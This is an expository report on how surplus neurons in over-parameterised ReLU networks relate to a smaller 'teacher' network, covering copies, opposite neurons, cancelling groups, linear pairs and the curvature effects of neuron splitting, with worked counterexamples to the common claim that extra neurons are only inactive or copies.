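# Neuron splitting in over-parameterised ReLU networks

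## The question, and the basic facts about ReLU neurons

A ReLU network is an artificial neural network whose hidden units, or neurons, apply the rectified linear unit σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Engineers usually build such networks with more neurons than the task requires, which makes them over-parameterised. A wide network can compute exactly the same function as a smaller one, which raises the question of what the extra neurons do. The usual answer is that each extra neuron is either inactive or a copy of a neuron in the smaller network, and that copies of the same neuron split the original's output weight between them.

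This is close to true for ReLU but not correct as stated, in large part because the usual wording leaves out a minus sign.

The simplest case has a single hidden layer. For an input x, which is a list of d numbers, the network computes

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x + b_m) + c.

Neuron i multiplies each input coordinate by one of its incoming weights w_i, adds the products and a bias b_i, and applies σ to this input sum. The network multiplies the result by the neuron's outgoing weight a_i, adds all m contributions, and adds an output bias c. Papers call this a shallow, one-hidden-layer or two-layer network (the last counts the output as a layer).

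### One neuron, and two changes that do nothing

For example, a neuron with two inputs might compute σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) and have outgoing weight 6. At the origin the input sum is −3, so the neuron contributes nothing, and the same is true everywhere on that side of the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 3. On the other side, its contribution grows in proportion to the distance from the line. At (2, 2) the input sum is 3 and the contribution is 18. The graph looks like a sheet of paper creased along the line, with one side flat and the other tilted upwards.

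The crease is the neuron's kink hyperplane, the set of inputs at which w_i·x + b_i = 0. It is a point with one input, a line with two, and a plane with three. The network's output is a sum of creased sheets, so it is made of flat pieces and can bend only along its neurons' kink hyperplanes. The position of the crease, the side that slopes, and the steepness of that slope determine a neuron's contribution. The gradient on the sloped side is a_i w_i, which is (6, 12) in the example.

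Reordering the neurons and rescaling their weights both leave the function unchanged. Reordering the neurons, each with its own weights, has no effect because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ and divides its outgoing weight by λ. The two factors cancel because σ(λz) = λσ(z) for positive λ. With λ = 2, the neuron above changes from 6σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) to 3σ(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6). At (2, 2) the input sum is now 6 and the contribution is 3 × 6 = 18, as before. At the origin the input sum is now −6 and the contribution is still zero.

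This does not hold for negative λ. With λ = −1 the neuron becomes −6σ(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 3), and its contribution changes from 0 to −18 at the origin and from 18 to 0 at (2, 2). The crease stays in the same place, but the neuron is now nonzero on the other side of it.

Reordering and positive rescaling preserve the network's function whatever the weights are. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, use the term "situation-dependent" for function-preserving changes that are possible only when the weights take particular values. A network with more neurons than it needs allows many changes of this second kind.

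### Teacher and student

To state the claim about extra neurons exactly, researchers compare two networks. The smaller one, the teacher, has k hidden neurons, the true units, and computes

g(x) = α_1 σ(ω_1·x + β_1) + … + α_k σ(ω_k·x + β_k) + γ.

The student is the wider network f, with m > k neurons. The teacher need not have been implemented, and can just be the smallest network that represents the function in question. The student has m − k surplus neurons, but this count doesn't identify which neurons are surplus. If two student neurons together compute what one teacher neuron computes, there is no basis for calling one the original and the other the extra.

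Two networks f and g are functionally equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every input x. This is a much stronger condition than agreement on a training set. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) treat it as the strictest of several notions of equivalence in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The weaker notions require only that the output stay the same on a given batch of data, or that its average over the data distribution stay the same.

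A network is identifiable if any other network of the same width that computes the same function differs from it only by reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons.

### Copies, opposites and inactive neurons

A neuron is a copy of another if its incoming weights and bias are together a positive multiple of the other's. It is an opposite neuron if they are a negative multiple. Outgoing weights play no part in either definition. A neuron is inactive if its outgoing weight is zero, in which case it contributes nothing, or if its incoming weights are all zero, in which case it contributes a constant that the output bias could supply instead. For the neuron σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) the cases look like this:

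| Incoming weights | Bias | Relation to σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) | Kink line | Sloped side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | −6 | copy, λ = 2 | x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 | the same |
| (−1, −2) | 3 | opposite neuron, λ = −1 | x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 | the other |
| (1, 2) | −1 | neither | x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, parallel | x₁ + 2x₂ > 1 |
| (0, 0) | 5 | inactive, a constant 5 | none | none |

If all possible inputs are considered, a neuron is inactive only when its incoming weights are all zero. A neuron with non-zero incoming weights always has half of the input space on its sloped side, however far away that half may be. Practitioners also call a neuron "dead" if it outputs zero on all of the training data. This is a weaker condition, because such a neuron may well respond to an input outside that data.

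In this report, a network is irreducible if it has no inactive neurons and no two neurons that are copies of each other. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, call such a network "admissible" and keep "irreducible" for a network that has the fewest neurons that can compute its function. A ReLU network can be admissible without having the fewest neurons. Xia and Xu give the example σ(u·x) − σ(−u·x) + σ(v·x) − σ(−v·x). If u and v point along different lines, none of these four neurons is inactive and no two are copies, but two neurons can compute the same function. This reduction is possible because each pair consists of opposite neurons.

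The word "collinear", which often appears in statements about extra neurons, does not make this distinction. Two vectors are ordinarily called collinear if one is a multiple of the other, with either sign. A proof that a student neuron is collinear with a true unit therefore doesn't establish whether it is a copy or an opposite. (The collinearity may also cover only the incoming weights and not the bias, in which case the two creases are parallel but may lie far apart, as in the third row of the table.) *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) introduces a separate term, "linearly semi-independent", for vectors neither of which is a non-negative multiple of the other.

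### The claim in two versions

Suppose the teacher is irreducible and the student is functionally equivalent to it. Under the strict version of the claim, every student neuron is either inactive or a copy of a true unit, meaning that (w_i, b_i) = λ(ω_j, β_j) for some true unit j and some λ > 0. The loose version allows any non-zero λ, so it also includes neurons whose weights and bias are a negative multiple of a true unit's.

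Both versions are false in general, because a student can match its teacher exactly even when some of its neurons face the opposite way from every teacher neuron and others bend along hyperplanes where the teacher has no kink. Each version can be proved under suitable conditions on the teacher and the student.

### Where the claim comes from

Research on whether a network's function determines its weights predates the current interest in very wide networks. In 1990, Robert Hecht-Nielsen began the search for weight changes that preserve a network's function. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann answered the question for networks with one hidden layer and the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. As Farrugia-Roberts explains in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Sussmann listed the obvious redundancies: a neuron with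 zero outgoing weight, a neuron with zero incoming weights, two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias, and two neurons whose incoming weights and biases differ only in sign. He proved that a tanh network with none of these redundancies has the fewest neurons that can compute its function, and that two such networks compute the same function only if reordering neurons and reversing the sign of all the weights of some of them turns one network into the other.

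Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), changing the sign of a tanh neuron's input z has the same effect as changing the sign of its outgoing weight. Rescaling z is different, because tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z), so a change in the outgoing weight cannot compensate for it. ReLU is nearly the opposite, in that the outgoing weight can compensate for multiplying z by a positive number but not for changing its sign.

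Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, characterised equivalent networks for a much wider class of activation functions. According to Petzka and colleagues' summary, the function must be bounded and approach a constant at both ends, but it need not be continuous. ReLU grows without limit for positive inputs, so the theorem does not cover it. In the same years, Albertini and Sontag proved a third family of results for smooth functions with certain derivatives at zero. These do not cover ReLU either, because it has no derivative at zero.

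These theorems concern networks without redundancy. For tanh networks with surplus neurons, Farrugia-Roberts listed all the possibilities. With exactly one surplus neuron there are three: a neuron that outputs a constant, a neuron with zero outgoing weight, or one needed neuron split in two. This is almost exactly the popular claim, which is correct here if we ignore signs. With two surplus neurons, the two can also share arbitrary incoming weights and have contributions that cancel. The claim therefore needs a qualification even for tanh, and people probably carried it over to ReLU without noticing that it needed a second one.

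Classifying equivalent ReLU networks took longer. Ramakrishnan writes that techniques for complete classifications had so far required analytic activation functions, which equal a power series near every point. ReLU is not analytic. The claim is a little too strong, because Petzka and colleagues had characterised equivalent ReLU networks with one hidden layer some years earlier. Beyond reordering, rescaling and the removal of inactive or duplicate neurons, both papers trace the remaining equivalences to the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, which relates a neuron to the one with its input weights and bias negated.

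Ramakrishnan calls a network well-behaved if reordering and rescaling its neurons gives every other choice of weights that computes the same function. Ramakrishnan also proves that these networks form a dense set, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any choice of weights. The exceptions still matter for the question of surplus neurons, because a student that is wider than its teacher and matches it exactly is always an exception. Padding the teacher to the student's width with neurons of zero outgoing weight leaves its function unchanged, and the incoming weights of those neurons can be anything. Farrugia-Roberts adds that training does not pick weights at random, so it may still end up in a set of measure zero.

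### Why it matters for reading neurons

Researchers who try to understand a trained network often ask what each neuron detects. Petzka and colleagues state a general rule that if a property is supposed to depend only on the function but is described through the weights, it must stay the same under every change of weights that preserves the function, or it is ill-defined. Consider a network whose only input is a temperature, with one neuron that has its kink at 30 degrees and slopes above it. If the strict version of the claim held, and an irreducible teacher existed for this network, the neuron would be one of the teacher's own units up to scale. It would then be fair to call it a detector of temperatures above 30, and any other network with the same function would have it too. If only the loose version held, another network with the same function might have a neuron that responds below 30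 instead. If neither version holds, the function as a whole may not bend at 30 degrees at all, and the label "detector of temperatures above 30" describes one choice of weights among many that would have given the same outputs.

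## Splitting, duplicating and switching off a neuron

Under the strict version of the claim, a surplus neuron can be a copy of a true unit or inactive. Both cases are easy to construct, and so is a group of active neurons that cancel one another, which the usual wording omits. For a few activation functions, these constructions are the only ones possible.

### Duplicating a neuron

Duplication keeps a neuron's incoming weights and bias and divides its outgoing weight into parts:

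a σ(w·x + b) = a′ σ(w·x + b) + a″ σ(w·x + b), with a′ + a″ = a.

Splitting the outgoing weight works for every activation function. The neuron 6σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) can become two neurons with outgoing weights 4 and 2, 5.9 and 0.1, or 10 and −4, since only the sum matters. At (2, 2), where the input sum is 3, the last pair contributes 30 and −12, which add up to the original 18. So a student neuron can lower the output at exactly the inputs where the true unit raises it, and still be a copy of that unit. Its contribution can also be far larger than the true unit's, because outgoing weights of 1,006 and −1,000 also sum to 6.

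If the network has several outputs, the outgoing weight to each output can be divided differently among the copies. A neuron with outgoing weights 6 and 1 to two outputs can become one copy with weights 6 and 0 and another with weights 0 and 1, which look like two neurons with separate functions. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) presents this freedom as an extension of the account in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021). The 2021 definition already seems to include it, because it requires only that the copies' outgoing weight vectors add up to the original vector.

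### Splitting the incoming weights

With ReLU it is also possible to divide the incoming weights and leave the outgoing weight alone. For any α between 0 and 1,

a σ(w·x + b) = a σ(αw·x + αb) + a σ((1−α)w·x + (1−α)b).

If z = w·x + b is positive, the two neurons output αz and (1−α)z, which add up to z. If z is negative, both input sums are negative, so both neurons output zero. The bias has to be divided in the same proportion as the weights, or the two neurons' creases would no longer coincide.

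The split fails if α is outside this range. For example, if α = 1.5, the other factor is −0.5, which makes the second neuron an opposite neuron. At z = −2, the pair outputs σ(−3) + σ(1) = 1, while the original neuron outputs 0.

Sareen and colleagues call this pre-activation splitting and describe it as a new symmetry of ReLU networks. It is a combination of two old ones. Duplicate the neuron with outgoing weights αa and (1−α)a, then rescale the first copy by λ = α and the second by λ = 1−α, and the result is the same. In general, a group of ReLU neurons with incoming weights and biases λ_i(w, b), where every λ_i is positive, and outgoing weights a_i replaces the original neuron exactly when

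λ_1 a_1 + λ_2 a_2 + … = a.

For instance, 6σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) equals 8σ(0.5x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) + σ(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6), since 0.5 × 8 + 2 × 1 = 6. Finding splits in a ReLU network therefore requires comparing the directions of the neurons' vectors of incoming weights and bias, not their sizes.

Few other activation functions allow an incoming-weight split. Such a split requires σ(αz) + σ(βz) = σ(z) for all z, and setting z = 0 gives σ(0) = 0. This rules out the sigmoid, which equals ½ at zero. The square of ReLU does allow it, but the factors must satisfy α² + β² = 1, as 0.6 and 0.8 do.

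### The same operations as matrices

Sareen and colleagues write both operations as matrices. Let W contain the incoming weights, with one row per hidden neuron, and let A contain the outgoing weights, with one column per neuron. An expansion replaces W with MW and A with AM⁺, where M has more rows than columns and M⁺M is the identity matrix. Their example expands two neurons to three by duplicating the first. M has rows (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it turns the input sums (z₁, z₂) into (z₁, z₁, z₂). Many choices of M⁺ are possible. Suppose the original outgoing weights are 6 and 2. If M⁺ has rows (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the new weights are 3, 3 and 2. If its rows are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), they are 5.4, 0.6 and 2.

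For the incoming-weight split, M has rows (½, 0), (½, 0) and (0, 1), and M⁺ has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The split replaces the first neuron with two, each with half the original's incoming weights and its full outgoing weight of 6.

In a network with no activation function, M⁺M = I would be enough, because M⁺ and M would be multiplied directly and cancel. Here σ is applied between them, so M has to satisfy M⁺σ(Mz) = σ(z) for every z. The matrices above satisfy this because each row of M picks out a single input sum and multiplies it by 1 or, for ReLU, by some positive number. A row that mixed z₁ and z₂ would fail, since σ(z₁ + z₂) is generally different from σ(z₁) + σ(z₂).

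Averaging the copies' incoming weights and adding their outgoing weights undoes a duplication. This leaves the function unchanged only if the incoming weights are exactly equal.

### Neurons that add nothing

If an inactive neuron has zero outgoing weight, its incoming weights and bias can take any values without changing the network's function. If it instead has zero incoming weights, its outgoing weight a can take any value, provided that the output bias changes by −aσ(b).

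A group of surplus neurons can also cancel out, as Farrugia-Roberts found for tanh. Suppose a student contains the two neurons 5σ(x₁ − x₂ + 1) and −5σ(x₁ − x₂ + 1). At (3, 0) they contribute 20 and −20, and they cancel at every other input too. Their shared incoming weights are arbitrary, so the teacher need not have a crease near x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0. Larger groups with shared incoming weights also cancel if their outgoing weights sum to zero, as 5, −2 and −3 do. For ReLU, the incoming weights may differ by positive scale factors λ_i, and the condition on the outgoing weights a_i becomes λ_1 a_1 + λ_2 a_2 + … = 0.

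Şimşek and colleagues call such neurons "zero-type", a term that also covers a single neuron with zero outgoing weight. In a cancelling pair, only the *sum* is zero. Each neuron is active on half of the input space and may have large weights, and deleting one neuron of the pair above changes the output by 20 at (3, 0). A search for surplus neurons that checks for small weights, inactivity, or no change in output when a neuron is removed would therefore miss both. Neither neuron is inactive, and neither has to be a copy of a true unit, so the strict version of the claim is false for every activation function once there are two surplus neurons. Repairing the claim requires merging copies before judging the neurons that remain.

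When a cancelling group lies on the same crease as a true unit, it can't be distinguished from part of a split of that unit. For example, if three copies of the same unit have outgoing weights of 6, 5 and −5, they could be the original unit plus a cancelling pair, or a three-way split.

### When these are the only possibilities

Şimşek and colleagues prove that for certain smooth activation functions nothing else can happen. Their theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The student's average loss is zero over a distribution that covers the whole input space, so the student and the teacher are functionally equivalent. The teacher has the fewest neurons that achieve zero loss, and its weights are unique up to reordering. The activation function σ must meet three conditions:

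- σ has derivatives of every order.
- σ(0) is not zero.
- At zero, infinitely many of the even-order derivatives of σ and infinitely many of the odd-order ones are non-zero.

Every zero-loss student then contains at least one copy of each true unit. A copy here has exactly the same incoming weights as the true unit, because these activation functions do not allow rescaling. The outgoing weights of all copies of a true unit add up to that unit's outgoing weights. The student's other neurons all belong to zero-type groups.

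The third condition excludes almost every activation function in common use. At zero, all even-order derivatives of tanh vanish, as do those of the sigmoid from the second onwards. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU, has only one non-zero odd-order derivative at zero, the first. ReLU has no derivative at zero. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, point out that GELU and SiLU, two other smooth relatives of ReLU, are each the sum of a linear function and an even function (one with the same value at z and −z). Their odd-order derivatives at zero therefore vanish from the third onwards, so the theorem does not cover them either. The 2021 paper's example of a function that qualifies is softplus(z) + α sigmoid(γz), with α and γ positive, where softplus supplies the even-order derivatives and the sigmoid supplies the odd-order ones.

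So the theorem applies to an activation function that hardly anyone uses. The proof is still worth following because it shows what goes wrong for the others.

First subtract the teacher from the student, and merge all neurons that have the same incoming weights. This leaves an identity

A_1 σ(W_1·x) + … + A_M σ(W_M·x) = constant,

in which the W_j are all different and non-zero. Each A_j is the student's total outgoing weight on W_j minus the teacher's. If every A_j is zero, then the copies of each true unit have the right total and the neurons on every other W_j cancel, which is what the theorem claims. (Neurons with zero incoming weights make up the constant. It must then be zero as well, and because σ(0) is not zero, their outgoing weights cancel too.)

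To show that every A_j is zero, choose a direction t in the input space for which the numbers β_j = W_j·t are all different and non-zero. Set x = st, and differentiate the identity n times with respect to s at s = 0. The result is

σ⁽ⁿ⁾(0) × (A_1 β_1ⁿ + … + A_M β_Mⁿ) = 0.

The bracket must be zero whenever the n-th derivative of σ at zero is non-zero. For large n, the term whose β has the largest absolute value dominates the bracket. For example, if the two largest values are 3 and 2, their tenth powers are 59,049 and 1,024, and the gap widens as n grows. The bracket can therefore stay zero as n grows only if the dominant term's coefficient A is zero. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms.

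The only obstacle is a tie between β and −β. Even values of n then give A_1 + A_2 = 0, and odd values give A_1 − A_2 = 0, so A_1 and A_2 are both zero. This step requires the activation to have infinitely many nonzero derivatives at 0 of both even and odd order. Softplus has infinitely many only of even order, so A_1 = −A_2 remains possible for neurons with opposite weights.

### Two neurons matched by three

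The smallest interesting case has a teacher with two neurons and a student with three. In this example, there are two inputs and the teacher is g(x) = 6σ(u·x) + 2σ(v·x), with u = (1, 2) and v = (3, −1). Without biases, the student has nine weights, two incoming and one outgoing for each neuron. If σ meets the theorem's conditions, every solution has one of the forms in the first three rows of this table.

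| Surplus neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Arrangements | Free numbers, smooth σ, no biases | Free numbers, ReLU with biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit duplicated | u, u, v | t, 6 − t, 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second unit duplicated | u, v, v | 6, t, 2 − t | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Zero outgoing weight | u, v, any w | 6, 2, 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Zero incoming weights | u, v, 0 | 6, 2, any a | 6 | (none) | 4 |

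An arrangement assigns each student neuron a role. The number of free numbers is the dimension of the family. The first two rows describe lines, because only t can vary. The third row describes a plane, because the idle neuron's two incoming weights can vary. With d inputs, its dimension would be d. The fourth row applies only to networks with biases. Without them, a neuron with zero incoming weights outputs σ(0), which is not zero, and there is no output bias to offset it.

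For networks with biases, the table shows the same possibilities that Farrugia-Roberts found for a tanh network with one surplus neuron. The dimensions are larger for ReLU because each neuron that contributes to the function can also be rescaled, and the idle neuron in the third row has a bias that can vary. The table lists the ReLU solutions that these operations produce, but opposite neurons can add more.

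There are 3 + 3 + 6 = 12 lines and planes in the smooth case, and they are all connected. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 act as u and v, and neuron 3 is idle. Since neuron 3 has zero outgoing weight, its incoming weights can move to u without changing the function. Neurons 1 and 3 are now copies, and the outgoing weight of 6 can pass gradually from neuron 1 to neuron 3. Once neuron 1's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can move anywhere. Neuron 3 now acts as u and neuron 1 is idle, and the student has computed the same function throughout. Each plane meets two lines and each line meets two planes, so the twelve form a closed ring, along which every neuron acts as u, acts as v and is idle at some point.

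### Counting the solutions for other widths

Şimşek and colleagues count the solution sets for any teacher width r and student width m. Each is an affine subspace, meaning a flat set such as a line or a plane that need not pass through the origin. Each subspace corresponds to one way of sorting the m student neurons into groups and assigning one group to each of the r true units, with any leftover groups being zero-type. There are T(r, m) ways to do this. T(2, 3) is 12, as above, and T(3, 4) is 60. For a teacher with four neurons and a student with ten, their formula gives 20,479,560.

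A subspace with j zero-type groups has dimension (m − r − j)·d_out + j·d_in, where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. Cancelling pairs first appear with two surplus neurons. In the example above, a fourth student neuron would raise the number of subspaces from 12 to 62. Twelve of the 62 contain a cancelling pair, and each of those has three dimensions: two for the pair's shared incoming weights and one for the size of its opposing outgoing weights.

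If the student is no wider than the teacher, the solutions are r! isolated points, one for each ordering of the neurons. One extra neuron joins them into one connected set through the three-step exchange described above.

Şimşek and colleagues also checked the classification on trained networks. They used a teacher with four neurons and the special activation function to generate targets at 1,681 points on a two-dimensional grid. All 50 students with ten neurons reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a zero-type group. Of the 500, 34 had zero outgoing weight and 54 belonged to cancelling pairs, so training does produce cancelling pairs, at least with this activation function. The theorem assumes inputs from the whole plane, so it did not guarantee this result for a finite grid.

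If a network too small to match the teacher is at a point where the gradient of its loss is zero, duplicating its neurons gives a wider network whose gradient is also zero. The wider network therefore inherits points where training can stall. When the teacher is large and the student has only a few surplus neurons, the subspaces of such points far outnumber the zero-loss subspaces. With many surplus neurons, the zero-loss subspaces are more numerous, under an assumption about how many such points the smaller networks have. These counts do not by themselves give the probability that training ends in either kind of subspace.

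### How splits change the curvature of the loss

Functionally equivalent students have the same loss, but the loss can rise at different rates when their weights change. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes how the loss curves around each student. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and an eigenvalue of zero means the loss is flat in that direction to second order.

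Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight with curvature h_in and one outgoing weight with curvature h_out. For simplicity, we ignore the interaction between the two weights. Now we duplicate the neuron evenly.

Each new outgoing weight affects the output exactly as the old one did, so the curvature is 2h_out when both move together and zero when they move equally in opposite directions. Each copied incoming weight now acts through half the outgoing weight, so the curvature is h_in/2 when both move together and again zero when they move equally in opposite directions. The network has gained two weights and two flat directions, and the product of the non-zero curvatures is still h_in × h_out.

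Sareen and colleagues prove a general version of this, with interactions included. In the case of one incoming and one outgoing weight, splitting a neuron into m parts in proportions α_1, …, α_m multiplies the product of the non-zero eigenvalues by

m(α_1² + … + α_m²).

This equals 1 for an even split and is larger for any other split. Splitting in proportions 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1.64, and splitting an outgoing weight of 6 into 10 and −4 gives about 6.4. The loss landscape is therefore noticeably steeper where the copies partly cancel each other.

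Two of the result's conditions matter here. First, the original Hessian must have no zero eigenvalues. A ReLU network fails this condition because it already has a flat direction, along which rescaling a neuron leaves the loss unchanged. Second, the split must divide as many weights as it copies. Duplicating a neuron with two incoming weights and one outgoing weight copies two and divides one, and by the formula in the paper's appendix, an even duplication then halves the product. Even splits therefore preserve the product in the simplest smooth networks, but not in general.

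The two new flat directions in the example also differ in how flat they are. Shifting any amount of outgoing weight from one copy to the other leaves the function unchanged. Moving the incoming weights of the two copies apart does change the function, but the loss grows only with the fourth power of the distance.

Duplicating a neuron can change the sum of the curvatures even when their product stays the same. Splitting it into m equal copies divides the total curvature of the copied weights by m and multiplies that of the divided weights by m. If the incoming weight has curvature 16 and the outgoing weight has curvature 1, the sum falls from 17 to 10 with two copies and to 8 with four, but eight copies raise it back to 10. Sareen and colleagues argue from this that wide networks have access to solutions with more even curvature, which are easier for gradient descent to reach. They describe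 this as a result about which solutions exist and leave open which ones training finds.

To test the predictions, they trained a three-neuron student to match a two-neuron teacher. They used the special activation function from the 2021 paper, so that every zero-loss student would be related to the teacher by the operations above. They trained until the loss was essentially zero. One student neuron reproduced one teacher neuron exactly. The other two shared the second teacher neuron's incoming weight of about 3, and their outgoing weights of 6.62 and 3.38 added up to its outgoing weight of 10. The formula gives a factor of about 1.1 for a split in these proportions. The measured eigenvalues agreed with the predicted ones to within 0.2%, and the student had two additional flat directions. When they compared whole Hessians, the sum and the product of the non-zero eigenvalues matched the predictions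 to within 0.03%. When they trained a ten-neuron student on a two-neuron teacher, eight neurons formed two groups of copies, and the outgoing weights of the other two cancelled.

The agreement is very close, but the networks are tiny and their activation function was chosen to exclude everything else. A larger comparison, between sigmoid networks with 32 and 187 neurons, used a student built by applying the operations directly, so it checks the algebra and not the outcome of training. Sareen and colleagues did train ReLU students at several widths and found that the curvature became more even as the width increased. This fits their account, but they did not check whether these students' neurons were copies of the teacher's.

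## Why the claim fails for ReLU: neurons that face the other way

The proof for smooth activation functions ran into one obstacle. For functions such as softplus, neurons with opposite incoming weights can balance each other in a way that the derivatives do not rule out. ReLU has the same weakness, and a single identity shows where it comes from. For every number z,

σ(z) − σ(−z) = z.

For every z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. If z = 3, the left side is 3 − 0, and if z = −2, it is 0 − 2. Each term has a kink at zero, but their difference is a straight line.

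Let z = w·x + b be a neuron's input sum. The identity z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) then describes two opposite neurons with outgoing weights 1 and −1. They share a kink hyperplane, and exactly one of them is active at every point off it. Their combined output is a linear function plus a constant, so it has no crease. Two such neurons form a linear pair.

Rearranging the identity gives σ(z) = σ(−z) + z. A network can therefore replace a neuron with its opposite if the rest of the network supplies the linear function z. This replacement is a flip, and a linear pair is one way to supply z. In a network with one hidden layer, only flips and linear pairs need to be added to the copies, inactive neurons and cancelling groups of the previous section.

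### When a student matches its teacher

Suppose the networks have one output and the k true units have k different kink hyperplanes. We remove the student's inactive neurons, moving any constants they contribute into the output bias, then group the remaining neurons by kink hyperplane.

For each hyperplane H, choose a function z_H(x) = w_H·x + b_H that is zero exactly on H. If H belongs to a true unit, choose that unit's own input sum. Every student neuron on H then has the input sum λz_H or −λz_H for some scale λ > 0. Since σ(λz) = λσ(z), a neuron with outgoing weight a contributes aλσ(z_H) in one case and aλσ(−z_H) in the other. Let A_H be the sum of aλ over the neurons that slope on the same side as z_H, and B_H the sum over those that slope on the opposite side. The whole group contributes

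A_H σ(z_H) + B_H σ(−z_H) = (A_H + B_H) σ(z_H) − B_H z_H.

However many neurons lie on H, their joint effect is one kink of strength A_H + B_H and one linear function, −B_H z_H. The student computes the teacher's function exactly when three things hold:

1. On each true unit's hyperplane, A_H + B_H equals that unit's outgoing weight.
2. On every other hyperplane, A_H + B_H = 0.
3. The functions B_H z_H, added over all hyperplanes, give a constant, and the student's output bias exceeds the teacher's by that constant.

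The last requirement means that the vectors B_H w_H add up to zero. The constant is then the sum of the B_H b_H.

Substitution shows that these requirements are sufficient. To see that they are also necessary, subtract the teacher from a student that matches it. This leaves

κ_1 σ(z_1) + … + κ_n σ(z_n) + ℓ(x) = 0 for every x,

where the z_i belong to different hyperplanes, each κ_i is the student's kink strength minus the teacher's, and ℓ is a linear function plus a constant. Take one of the hyperplanes, H_1, and a point p on it that lies on none of the others. Such a point exists because each of the other hyperplanes either misses H_1 or crosses it in a set of lower dimension, and finitely many of these sets cannot cover H_1. In a small enough ball around p, only the term κ_1 σ(z_1) can bend. Its gradient is zero on one side of H_1 and κ_1 w_1 on the other, while the gradients of all the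 other terms are the same on both sides. The total is zero throughout the ball, so its gradient cannot jump, and κ_1 must be zero. The same argument works for every hyperplane. Only ℓ(x) = 0 is left, which is the third requirement.

Petzka and colleagues prove this independence as a lemma. Neurons with different kink hyperplanes are linearly independent, even if a non-zero linear function joins the list. They also show that it is not enough for the neurons merely to be active on different regions, using this network of six neurons:

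σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂).

None of the six neurons is inactive and no two are copies, but the network computes x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂), which is zero at every input. ReLU does not have the "independence property", Albertini and Sontag's earlier name for the stronger condition that any neurons computing different functions are linearly independent.

The requirements preserve part of the original claim. A true unit's outgoing weight is not zero, so at least one student neuron must lie on its hyperplane, and the student reproduces every crease of the teacher at the right strength. But the crease depends only on the sum A_H + B_H, so the student's neurons there may be active on either side of the hyperplane. On a hyperplane where the teacher has no crease, A_H = −B_H. If both are zero, the neurons form cancelling groups; otherwise, they act as a linear pair.

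If the teacher also has opposite neurons on one hyperplane, the same calculation applies to both networks. Their kink strengths must match on every hyperplane, and their linear parts may differ only by a constant. If the networks have several outputs, each output's outgoing weights must meet these requirements separately.

### Three neurons in place of one

The smallest failure needs one true unit and two surplus neurons. For any number s,

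σ(z) = σ(−z) + σ(z + s) − σ(−z − s) − s.

The second and third neurons form a linear pair that computes z + s. The output bias removes s, and adding the remaining z to σ(−z) gives σ(z).

Take the neuron 6σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) as the teacher, so that z = x₁ + 2x₂ − 3, and let s = 5. The table checks the student at an input on each side of its two creases and at one between them:

| Input | z | 6σ(−z) | 6σ(z + 5) | −6σ(−z − 5) | Output bias | Student | Teacher |
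|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3 | 0 | 48 | 0 | −30 | 18 | 18 |
| (0, 0) | −3 | 18 | 12 | 0 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −2) | −10 | 60 | 0 | −30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |

This student is a counterexample to both versions of the claim. Its first neuron is the opposite of the true unit, which the strict version forbids. The other two have their crease at x₁ + 2x₂ = −2, where the teacher is flat, so neither is a positive or negative multiple of the true unit. The student has no copies to merge. Deleting the linear pair changes the output by 6(z + 5), so the pair is not a cancelling group, which could be deleted without changing the function.

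The number s can take any value, so the pair's crease can lie at any distance from the teacher's. With s = 1,000 it lies at x₁ + 2x₂ = −997. With s = 0, all three neurons share the teacher's crease, the first and third cancel, and the second is the original unit. A student can therefore start from an ordinary solution with a cancelling pair and move continuously, without changing its function, to a solution that contains no copy of the original unit.

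In this example the pair's crease has to be parallel to the teacher's, because the pair must supply a function with the same gradient as z. If several true units flip together, the pair needs to supply only the sum of their gradients, and its crease can run in a new direction:

σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) = σ(−x₁) + σ(−x₂) + σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(−x₁ − x₂).

At (3, −1), the left side is 3 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 1 + 2 − 0, so both equal 3. At (−2, −5), the left side is 0 and the right side is 2 + 5 + 0 − 7, which is also 0. The teacher's neurons bend along the two axes, while the student also has two neurons that bend along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0. The identity is the six-neuron zero network with some of its terms moved to the other side. It contains no biases, so the claim fails even for networks without them, which many theoretical papers study.

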